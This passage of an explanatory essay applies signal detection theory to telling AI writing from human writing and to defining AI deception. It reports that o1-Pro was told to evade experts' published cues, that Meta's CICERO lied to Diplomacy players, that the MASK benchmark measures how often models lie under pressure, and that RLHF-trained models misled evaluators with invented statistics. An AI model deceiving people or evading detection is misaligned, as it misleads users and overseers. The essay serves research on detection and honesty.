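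The other four experts coped with the new model, so a new release doesn't make every examiner obsolete. Experts also had only limited trouble when switching between companies' models. Expert 2, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on a list of typical AI words, caught 80 percent of Claude's articles but also accused 30 percent of the human writers. Three other experts who had never used Claude caught at least 96.7 percent of its articles. Judges who rely on a single cue seem to be at greater risk of such errors than those who use several.

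Experts can also speed up evasion by explaining what they look for. Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of clues, compiled the lists into a guide and gave it to o1-Pro with instructions to avoid everything in it. The experts' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles, but the experts became less confident. Expert 1 falsely accused 23 percent of the human writers, up from at most 7 percent in any earlier batch. An institution that publishes its examiners' methods so that accused people can challenge them also gives those methods to anyone who wants to avoid detection.

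All these articles came from 2024 models. The five experts' near-perfect record shows that those models left signs a skilled reader could find, not that an editor would catch an article from a model released in late 2026. To test that, the editor would need a fresh set of articles from the new model, mixed with human ones, and enough of them to tell skill from luck. But Expert 3 would have passed such a test on the first three batches and then missed 55 of the next 60 AI articles.

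## The case for the ideal observer

Expert 3 missed nearly all the o1-Pro articles, but the other four experts caught most of them, so the articles still contained clues. If all five had failed, it would be unclear whether the clues had disappeared or the experts had overlooked them. The ideal observer would settle the question because it has to guess only when there are no clues.

The ideal observer is the right reference observer for a claim about the output rather than about its readers. Strictly speaking, an AI's writing is indistinguishable from human writing only if the ideal observer can't tell the two apart.

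### The best that any observer can do

The ideal observer compares each text's likelihood ratio with a cut-off. If human and AI texts are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that cut-off is 1.

Suppose a question has only three possible replies, which people and an AI give with these probabilities:

| Reply | Human | AI | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yeah" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
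| "Yes" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| "Certainly" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The ideal observer attributes "yes" and "certainly" to the AI. It correctly identifies 90 percent of the AI's replies and mistakes 40 percent of the people for the AI, so it is right 75 percent of the time. No other rule can do better, because the ideal observer picks the likelier source for every reply.

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two sources are. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each reply, ignore the minus signs, add the differences up and halve the total. Here that gives ½ × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5. TV is also the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any observer can achieve, in this case 0.9 − 0.4. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, as Schnell explains,

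best accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

The best observer does no better than chance when TV is 0 and is never wrong when TV is 1. A TV of 1 requires that no text could come from both sources. Two bell curves with a d′ of 1 have a TV of 0.38, which corresponds to 69 percent accuracy for an unbiased judge with that sensitivity.

TV also limits the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

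AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The bound holds because, at every cut-off, the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV and can never exceed 1. The right-hand side is the area under the highest ROC curve these limits allow. For the three replies, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The area under an observer's curve equals its expected accuracy in a forced choice, so no observer could be right more than 87.5 percent of the time when comparing a human reply with an AI one. With a TV of 0.1, the limits are 55 percent for single texts and 59.5 percent for pairs.

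The ideal observer doesn't always reach the second bound. For the three replies, its area is only 0.805. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a likelihood-ratio detector reaches the bound for any two distributions, but that is true only of the formula for best accuracy.

Useful detection can require that the distributions of AI and human text hardly overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues consider a plagiarism detector that catches at least 90 percent of AI texts and accuses at most 1 percent of human writers. Such a detector can exist only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is at least 0.89.

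### How evidence adds up

The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI output depends on how much the observer sees. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that if the two sources differ at all, the TV between collections of independent posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. If the TV for a single post is a small δ, a reliable verdict may take on the order of 1/δ² posts.

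Suppose the evidence in each post follows one of two bell curves with a TV of 0.1 between them. With one post, the ideal observer has a d′ of 0.25 and is right 55 percent of the time. d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent posts, so after 100 posts it is 2.5 and accuracy is 90 percent. After 400 posts, d′ is 5 and accuracy is above 99 percent.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this idea with a simple classifier, whose AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal spread, doubling the evidence would raise the AUROC from 0.73 to only about 0.81, so something else probably helped, perhaps the way the researchers built their training pairs. Posts from a real account are less informative than independent ones, since ten posts about the same football match partly repeat each other.

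An observer who can ask questions has a further advantage. Schnell describes an interrogator who chooses each question to make a person and a machine respond as differently as possible, which increases the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of conversation. An instructor who asks a student to defend an essay does something similar, whereas a detector has only the essay's text.

### Efficiency

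The square-root rule gives a natural way to compare a real observer with the ideal one:

efficiency = (observer's d′ / ideal observer's d′)²

Suppose the ideal observer reaches a d′ of 2.5 on 100 posts and a human moderator reaches 1.25. The moderator's efficiency is 25 percent, because the ideal observer would need only 25 of the posts to match the moderator.

Vision scientists have long compared people with ideal observers. They can often calculate what the ideal observer would do because they create the images and know the images' statistics exactly. Lago, Abbey and Eckstein (2020), in *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images*, generated stacks of 100 noisy image slices and hid a simulated abnormality in half of the stacks. Undergraduates were much worse at finding a tiny spot when they had to search a whole stack than when they searched a single slice or knew where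 to look. They didn't have the same difficulty with a larger blob, which is easier to see in peripheral vision.

The ideal observer and other standard models failed to predict this pattern, but a model that includes the loss of visual detail away from the point of gaze did predict it. People missed spots that were in the images because they couldn't look directly at every part of every slice.

### How people miss the clues

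Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison for text, to separate failures of encoding, where the text contains no clue to its source, from failures of readout, where the judge doesn't use the clues. They asked people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to explain what characters were thinking or doing in short stories about lying, irony and misunderstanding. They kept only correct explanations, so that a mistake about the story couldn't reveal its source, and paired each AI explanation with a human one for the same question.

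The researchers then recruited 3,824 people to judge one pair each. Half had to pick the AI answer and half the human one. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged the pairs that contained answers from its own model generation.

When people had to identify the AI answer, their published d′ fell from 1.36 for GPT-4's answers to 0.77 for GPT-5's. GPT-5 as a judge reached 2.09. These figures aren't directly comparable with the forced-choice results in earlier sections, because Zhao and colleagues don't divide by √2 to account for the judge having two answers to compare. The table shows their results after that division.

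| Judge | AI answers from | d′, finding the AI answer | d′, finding the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.56 | −0.78 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.48 | 1.42 |

Finding the AI answer in a pair and finding the human answer are logically the same task, since anyone who finds one has also found the other, so an ideal observer would do equally well at both. But people did worse when they had to find the human answer, and GPT-4 went from usually right to usually wrong. The pairs were identical in both tasks, so the difference must come from how the judges used them.

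To measure what the answers contained, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typos. It identified the source in 98.3 percent of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5 percent of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5's answers were therefore harder to tell from human ones, but far from indistinguishable. The classifier's accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the paper doesn't say whether the researchers tested it on pairs it hadn't trained on. But the verdicts of GPT-5, which had no training on these pairs, support the same conclusion.

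The classifier can stand in for the ideal observer in a rough calculation of efficiency, but the d′ values in the table need another adjustment first. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair, from four judgments in each order, and corrected for perfect scores. With so few judgments, the correction caps every value in the table at about 1.81, even for a judge who is always right. The d′ values imply that people were right about 78 percent of the time when identifying GPT-4's answers and 66 percent when identifying GPT-5's. GPT-5 was right about 92 percent of the time.

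On these estimates, people's efficiency was about 13 percent with GPT-4's answers and 8 percent with GPT-5's. GPT-5's own efficiency was about 90 percent. A true ideal observer would do at least as well as any classifier on new pairs, so the real efficiencies are probably lower.

People's accuracy fell from 78 to 66 percent with GPT-5's answers, partly because the answers contained less information and partly because people used it less well. If people had kept their 13 percent efficiency, they would have been right about 70 percent of the time, so about 8 of the 12 points came from the loss of information and 4 from poorer use of it. Among people who had to find the human answer, accuracy fell from about 73 to 56 percent, and poorer use of the information explains more than half of that drop.

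People seem to have relied on an outdated clue. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, but GPT-5's weren't, and people still gave considerable weight to length. GPT-5's answers could instead be identified by their denser punctuation and lack of typos. Frequent chatbot users made better use of these clues and were better at finding the AI answer.

GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. It usually named features it had relied on, but sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, while its verdicts treated detail as a sign of a human. A school that used such a model to judge essays couldn't assume that its stated reasons showed how it reached the verdict.

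### What a 73 percent pass rate shows

In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, interrogators judged GPT-4.5, when prompted to adopt a persona, to be the human 73 percent of the time. As with the TikTok persona, they were responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73 percent of the time, so an ideal observer would be right at least that often.

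The interrogator has to decide between two arrangements, one with the machine on the left and one with it on the right. The formula for best accuracy implies that 73 percent accuracy requires a total variation distance of at least 0.46 between the two arrangements.

If there are enough games to rule out luck, a pass rate of 73 percent is stronger evidence that an AI can be told apart from humans than a pass rate of 50 percent, which leaves open whether any clues separate the two. GPT-4.5 passes when the reference observer is an ordinary user but fails when it is the ideal observer.

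Hager and colleagues confirmed this with transcripts from the same experiment. On the conversations involving a persona, the original interrogators were right 39.9 percent of the time, so reversing their verdicts would make them right 60.1 percent of the time. GPTZero did well on the same conversations.

They also trained two classifiers on the transcripts. One used only how often the witnesses used each word and was right 47 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The other, a small language model called DistilBERT, was right 78 percent of the time, so someone who had tried only the first might have wrongly concluded that there was nothing in the transcripts to find.

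### Stand-ins for the ideal observer

The best available detectors are now nearly perfect on many kinds of text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single document and asked who had written it, without web access or examples. They used 36,427 documents from 24 collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only 1 of 9,687 human-written English texts (0.01 percent). Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97 percent, with no false alarms.

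Given the gap between the two rates, the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI texts in these collections is at least 0.97. If half of the texts came from an AI, an ideal observer would be right at least 98.5 percent of the time. AI texts can pass as human with ordinary readers and still be almost completely distinguishable from human texts.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is about the labels. Gemini flagged as AI-written 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labeled human, but nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles. In a smaller sample, Gemini detected the AI's involvement only 79 percent of the time when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose. An AI had changed about 2 percent of the words in some of those texts, and it isn't obvious that a judge should call them AI-written. One of the researchers works for Pangram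 and another for Google DeepMind, though a rival company's model, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest average accuracy of the language models on the smaller sample.

These stand-ins have improved quickly. On the same sample, GPT-4o judged who wrote the prose with an average accuracy of 55 percent, compared with 75 percent for GPT-5.2 and 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A researcher who treated GPT-4o as the ideal observer in 2024 would therefore have badly underestimated how much information the documents contained about who wrote them.

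*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults who had judged the same set of real photographs and AI versions, one image at a time. The best models available in June 2026 only matched adults in their twenties, who were right 88.5 percent of the time. In July, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol surpassed them with 92.8 percent.

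Claude Fable 5 had an even higher d′, 3.41 compared with 3.13 for gpt-5.6-sol and about 2.4 for young adults. It identified all 132 AI images but also called 23 percent of the real photographs AI, so its overall score was 88.6 percent, the same as the young adults'. A judge with that d′ and a neutral cut-off would be right about 96 percent of the time. An ideal observer would use all the evidence and choose the best cut-off, whereas Fable 5 used the evidence well but set its cut-off poorly.

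The models' verdicts also depended on which four labeled practice images they saw before the test, though this shouldn't matter. When the researchers repeated the test with different practice images, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. Some of these changes were random variation between runs, but an ideal observer's answers would not change for either reason.

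A language model can even contain information that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six openly available models as they read German texts. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models didn't when asked, and often rated the human texts as more AI-like. Turning the models into assistants made this worse, lowering the d′ of their answers by 0.34 on average.

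Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to one model's training. This taught the model a rule that improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made them systematically wrong on chat messages. If a model fails to recognize AI text when asked, the problem may be in how it turns what it has read into an answer, and another method could still identify the source.

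### What a failed detector cannot prove

The main objection to using the ideal observer is that researchers can only test stand-ins for it, whose failure proves little. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, explains that if a classifier's true accuracy is a on equal numbers of each kind of text, then the total variation distance (TV) is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90 percent therefore shows that TV is at least 0.8, while an accuracy of 50 percent shows only that TV is at least 0, which is always true.

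Estimating the distributions directly is also difficult. Sadasivan and colleagues simplified the problem by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and comparing sequences of groups instead of words. Their estimated TV between human text and the output of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell as the model got larger. But merging words can hide differences but not create them, so the true TV may have fallen less, or not at all.

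Chakraborty and colleagues, by contrast, probably overestimated how well the best possible detector can perform. They estimated that its AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences, using 500 human and 500 AI passages from each of two collections. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample that small. Two samples from the same author would hardly overlap either, so the method can find a large difference where there is none.

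### Many kinds of human writer

Even with unlimited data, someone would have to decide which humans to include. An ideal observer that knows the average distribution of human writing makes the fewest mistakes overall, but it may make nearly all of those mistakes about the same people.

Suppose 95 percent of students write in ways that no AI does, and 5 percent write exactly as the AI does. TV is 0.95, so with equal numbers of human and AI essays the ideal observer is right 97.5 percent of the time. The only students it accuses are the 5 percent, and it accuses them every time, because an essay in their style is 20 times as likely to come from the AI as from a random student.

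Garland shows that better engineering can't remove this problem. If a fraction π of students write within a TV of δ from the AI, a detector that catches a share β of AI essays must have an average false-alarm rate of at least

π × (β − δ)

If 10 percent of students are within 0.05 of the AI and the detector catches 80 percent of AI essays, it must wrongly accuse at least 7.5 percent of honest students on average. If the university instead caps each student's risk of false accusation at 1 percent, and the closest student is 0.05 from the AI, the detector can catch at most 6 percent of AI essays.

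Garland offers these numbers as illustrations, not measurements. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that so much overlap is unusual, at least in the collections they used. If a detector catches 97 percent of AI texts with one false alarm in 9,687 human texts, few of those texts can come from writers who closely resemble the AI. By Garland's inequality, at most about one human text in 9,000 came from a writer within 0.05 of the AI, or one in 1,600 if Gemini raised so few false alarms by luck.

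A detector that performs well on average across many collections could still misjudge the writing of a particular group. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12 percent, so the AI-edited essays were more likely to pass as human. Another team built detectors for one standardized exam and found no sign of bias against non-native speakers. A detector's accuracy on one population is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

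Knowing the individual writer would help. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews, using only the text. If someone has published a lot online, a judge may be able to compare a suspicious text with that person's style rather than with human writing in general. Most students haven't published enough for this, but a university could keep samples of their supervised writing.

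### A standard that almost nothing meets

A strict ideal observer would reject nearly every machine. Suppose a chatbot writes just like people except that it uses slightly more semicolons. Over enough messages, the ideal observer would identify it almost every time, though no user would notice or be harmed.

If passing as human means matching the whole distribution of human writing, no individual person passes, because everyone has habits that most other people don't. For example, if a retired sailor always writes about boats, an ideal observer with enough of his letters could tell that they weren't drawn from the general population. A machine could meet this standard only by imitating a different person each time, in proportion to how common each kind of writer is.

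The obvious fix is to allow a small difference and limit how much the observer sees, as Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) do in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. They also define a strict version, in which one system must respond almost exactly as another would in every context, but they consider this a very strong requirement that nobody can properly test because there are infinitely many contexts.

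Their main test instead uses a copy of one of the two systems as the judge. System A passes against system B if a copy of B, after questioning a hidden partner, can't reliably tell whether the partner is another copy of B or A imitating B. "Reliably" means being right more than ½ + ε of the time, where ε is a small margin that the tester chooses. A more general version lets any third system be the judge, so the result always refers to a stated observer. Another version lets the margin depend on how many messages the systems exchange.

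Mitropolsky and colleagues say the closest precedent for the last version is Shieber's 2007 paper, which treats the Turing test as an interactive proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time and computing power questions a more powerful prover, choosing its questions cleverly, and decides whether to believe it.

### Observers with limited computers

Limits on computing can greatly affect what an observer can detect. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short secret number into a long string of digits that look random. With unlimited time, an observer could try every possible secret number to see whether any produces the string. The total variation (TV) distance between the generator's output and truly random digits is therefore almost 1. But for a good generator, the search would take longer than anyone could wait, and no known practical test does noticeably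 better than guessing. Cryptographers call such output indistinguishable from random because they assume the observer has a realistic computer.

The same restriction would make the ideal observer more useful for judging AI output. A tester could consider the best judge that costs less than five cents per document, rather than the best conceivable judge. Desai and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram 4.1 at $376, so the first would qualify and the second wouldn't. This observer still isn't fully known, since somebody might build a better detector within the same price limit, but it wouldn't reject a chatbot for a difference that only an impossible calculation could reveal.

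### Observers with a key

Secret knowledge can make detection trivial. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a system that asks its partner for a password known only to copies of itself. Any imitator that hasn't learned the password fails, however good it is otherwise.

A watermark gives the holder of a key a similar advantage. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a common method in which the software sorts the possible next words into a green and a red list, based on the preceding words, and makes the model favor green ones. Someone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green words, while other readers see ordinary prose.

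Suppose people choose a green word half of the time and the watermarked model does so 70 percent of the time. In a 200-word text, a person would use about 100 green words and the model about 140, each with a standard deviation of about 7. The key-holder's d′ is nearly 6, so mistakes would be very rare. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be high, in which case their bound allows accurate detection.

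A watermarked text can therefore pass as human with everyone except the company that produced it, which holds the watermark key. The key is irrelevant if a regulator wants to know whether readers will take the text for human writing, because readers don't have it. The key-holder is the right reference observer when the question is whether anyone could trace the text afterwards. But the key helps only with text from models that use that watermark. If a text has an ordinary number of the watermark's green words, the key-holder still has to work out whether a person or another company's model wrote it.

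## Deception about facts: whose false belief counts

A watermark may show which company's model wrote a text, but not whether the text is true. Often readers can't tell from the words alone either. "The bridge is open" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, after a flood, and analyzing the sentence won't show which day it is. To judge whether a claim is true, people also have to use what they know about the world and about the speaker's reasons for making it.

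Researchers also disagree about whether deception needs an observer. Some definitions require somebody to end up with a false belief, while some tests assess only the speaker.

### Definitions that need a victim

*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* explains that people generally understand deception as intentionally giving somebody a false belief. It doesn't require words. Someone who hides the last chocolate bar may deceive a housemate into thinking there is none left.

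It is hard to say whether an AI system intends anything, so *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception without requiring intent. It uses the term for "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" in pursuit of some outcome other than telling the truth. On this definition, a system can deceive without having beliefs or goals if it regularly misleads people because it is optimizing for something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing users.

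One of their examples is CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to help England defend itself, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. Another time, after a ten-minute outage, it told a human player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Ward and colleagues' *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) gives a stricter definition, under which the deceiver must intentionally cause the false belief and must not believe the claim. They define belief and intention by how a system acts, so that the definition can apply to software. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues' paper, requires the false belief to benefit the deceiver. All of these definitions require someone to hold the false belief.

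A lie that nobody believes usually does little harm, so this requirement makes sense. But it makes deception harder to measure. CICERO's transcripts show its promise to England and its plans with Germany, but they don't directly show what the person playing England believed. Experienced Diplomacy players expect betrayal, and some may not have trusted the promise.

### A test that needs no victim

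*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate lying from ignorance by comparing what a language model states with what it seems to believe. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent.

The researchers first give the model a reason to misstate a fact, for example by asking for a press statement that would look better with a false figure. Then they ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no questions, they add two related questions as a check. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief.

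Of ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27 percent of the examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 percent. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate about the facts (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A study that counted only readers' false beliefs would have mixed these two trends, because a reader can get the same false belief from a model that gets the fact wrong by mistake as from one that lies.

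MASK and the definition by Park and colleagues can give opposite verdicts on the same output.

| Case | Deception for Park and colleagues? | Lie in MASK? |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to imitate human writing repeats a popular myth, gives the same answer when asked neutrally, and misleads its readers | Yes | No |
| A model writes a press release that contradicts its neutral answers, and nobody believes it | No | Yes |
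| A model trained to sell products regularly leaves out their faults, and buyers assume there are none | Yes | No |

A lie can leave the reader with a true belief. If a model wrongly believes that a bridge is closed but says under pressure that it is open, the model has lied, but the reader now correctly believes that the bridge is open.

MASK doesn't show whether a lie would fool anybody. Ren and colleagues' formal definition of lying includes an intent to make somebody believe the statement, but they built that intent into the scenarios and didn't check whether the model had it. The potential victims also differ between scenarios. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of prompt. In one, the model privately receives the facts and an incentive to give the user a false story, so the user is the victim. In another, the user asks for disinformation,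 so the victims would be unknown readers. MASK counts either case as one lie.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score, even if its evasions misled people. The scoring is also inexact, so small differences between models mean little. Another language model extracts the answers from the responses, and when the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time.

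Developers can use MASK to test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs, and they don't need to recruit anyone to do it. A regulator still needs human participants to measure how many people a model misleads.

### Rational and credulous listeners

In economists' standard model of a speaker who has a reason to mislead, the speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener knows what the speaker wants and reasons perfectly. Such a listener may learn little from a biased speaker but isn't misled on average. For example, if every reference letter calls the applicant outstanding, a rational employer ignores the word.

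Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add listeners who believe whatever they hear. Suppose the truth is a number x, and the speaker wants the audience's average belief to be higher by b. If a share α of the audience is credulous and the rest are rational, the speaker will claim

x + b/α

Rational listeners know b and α, so they subtract b/α and arrive at the truth. Credulous listeners are wrong by b/α. The average belief is then x + b, which is what the speaker wanted.

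For example, an analyst knows that a share is worth $100 and wants investors to value it at $105 on average. If a quarter of them are credulous, the analyst claims it is worth $120. The credulous investors believe this, and the others correctly infer that it is worth $100. If education then reduces the credulous share to 5 percent, the analyst claims it is worth $200. The average error is still $5, but each credulous investor is now wrong by $100 instead of $20.

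The model is exaggerated because it has no penalty for lying, no upper limit on claims and no credulous investor who rejects an absurd price. It still shows how an average over the whole audience can hide what happens to the people who are deceived. Real listeners often fall between its two types. In David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel's theory of deception (2010), listeners understand the speaker's strategy only in broad terms. They might know how often analysts exaggerate in general, but not that analysts do it most when their bank is selling the shares.

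The ideal observer is therefore a much more lenient standard for deception than for passing as human. Given enough text, it can identify almost any machine that tries to pass as human. But it expects lies and allows for them, so almost no liar would count as systematically deceptive by this standard. A company that sold fake cancer cures could argue that a perfectly rational buyer would never have believed its claims.

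A rational listener can still be wrong in a particular case. Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars, half of them faulty. The dealer describes all 50 sound cars as sound, admits the faults in 25 of the others and describes the remaining 25 as sound. A rational buyer who knows this thinks any car the dealer calls sound has a two-thirds chance of being sound, which is correct on average. But if the car is one of the 25 faulty cars that the dealer called sound, the buyer is two-thirds confident of something false.

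This is deception by the definition in Sobel (2019), *Lying and Deception in Games*. A message is deceptive if the belief it produces is a mixture of the belief that another available message would have produced and a belief that rules out the truth. If the dealer had admitted the fault, the buyer would have been certain of it. The buyer's actual belief is one-third that certainty and two-thirds certainty that the car is sound.

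Sobel judges deception by comparing the message with what the speaker could have said instead, not with what the listener believed beforehand. A chatbot's answer can therefore be deceptive even if it leaves the user better informed than before. Lying depends only on what the speaker believes and what the words mean, so an inflated reference letter is a lie even if every employer discounts it correctly and nobody is deceived.

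These definitions classify poker bluffs differently. Park and colleagues count it as deception when Pluribus, a poker-playing AI, bluffs people into folding. Kartik and colleagues wouldn't, because they distinguish a false belief from a merely imprecise one. A player who knows exactly how often Pluribus bluffs will still fold to some of its bluffs. By Sobel's definition, that player can be deceived in a single hand, but not on average over many hands.

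### How well people spot lies

Signal detection theory applies to judgments of truth if false statements are treated as the signal. A hit is then calling a false statement false, a false alarm is calling a true statement false, and a positive criterion c indicates a bias towards belief.

Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of many experiments in which people judged, without special training or equipment, whether somebody was lying. On average, they correctly identified 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths. Treating lies as the signal, the hit rate is 0.47 and the false-alarm rate is 0.39. People were only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths (d′ is about 0.20) and leaned towards belief (c is about 0.18). Professionals such as police officers did no better than others.

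The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the tendency to believe others with truth-default theory. People believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a fact that doesn't fit. Levine considers this sensible because most people are honest most of the time.

The arithmetic supports him. If 10 percent of statements are lies, a person with the average hit and false-alarm rates from the experiments would judge about 60 percent of the statements correctly, while someone who believed everything would be right 90 percent of the time. Believing everything is more accurate unless more than about 45 percent of statements are lies.

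The credulity that a biased speaker exploits in the economists' model can therefore be a good policy when lies are rare and hard to spot, but it is a bad one if a speaker lies often or a single lie can cost somebody their savings.

The judges in such experiments usually can't check the facts, so they rely on the speaker's words and manner. Outside the laboratory, people often discover lies later, from documents, witnesses or confessions. An auditor with access to a company's accounts is therefore a very different observer from a detective watching a suspect's face. AI-written claims come with no face to watch, so the expert examiner should be somebody who knows the subject or has the time and means to check.

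### True and false news

Readers of news may have seen a claim before or want it to be true. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues reanalyzed studies in which participants judged the accuracy of real and fake headlines. Two of the studies had concluded that people fall for fake news more because of lazy thinking than because of political bias.

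The reanalysis found evidence for both. People who did better on a short test of analytical thinking had a higher d′ when judging headlines. But participants also leaned more towards belief when a headline suited their politics, whether or not it was true, and analytical thinkers showed as much of this bias as anyone else. Analytical thinkers were also somewhat more likely to dismiss both real and false headlines, though this was clear only in the combined data and one of the two studies.

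Participants were more inclined to believe headlines they had seen before, and in the combined data they were also worse at telling real ones from fake ones. A test that shows people a false claim once may therefore underestimate how many will believe it after seeing it in their feeds for a week.

So the same person can be harder or easier to deceive depending on the claim. If a chatbot invents a scandal about a politician, few people may believe it in a test on the politician's supporters, but many may in a test on opponents.

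### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer convincing mistakes, this training could make the language model more convincing without making it more accurate.

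Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now several generations old. In a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In a programming test, students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it.

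The researchers used two reward models for the reading test, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one trained on judgments of this task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, to imitate how the students checked them. The table compares the evaluators' results before and after RLHF.

| Test | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken verdicts overall | Rough d′ |
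|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 0.4 → −0.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 0.9 → 0.3 |

The d′ values are estimates that assume about half of the reading answers and 35 percent of the programs were correct, both before and after training. The acceptance rates also cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. But the evaluators clearly became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in the second test they did worse than chance.

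In the first reading test, c also rose, from about 0.15 to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The evaluators may have become more trusting, but they would also accept more answers without changing their standards if the model made all its answers, right and wrong, more convincing. Batailler and colleagues note the same ambiguity with repeated headlines, which may lower readers' standards or just seem more believable.

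The evaluators' comments suggest how the wrong answers became more convincing. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented better evidence, including statistics. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

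The deceived observer in this study is an evaluator with only a few minutes. For the reading test, people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so the passages contained enough information to expose the mistakes. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models would also have deceived evaluators with more time or greater skill.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, question whether ordinary training would produce these results. They examined the code and found that the reading passages had been cut so short that about 87 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models were never given the passages. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, the model can learn little except how to sound right.

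They repeated the first reading test with the full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original study. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The original result therefore seems fragile. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

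Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three tests and recruited no human evaluators. Their results weaken the claim that standard RLHF caused people to accept more wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' trained models, but don't change the fact that people did accept more.

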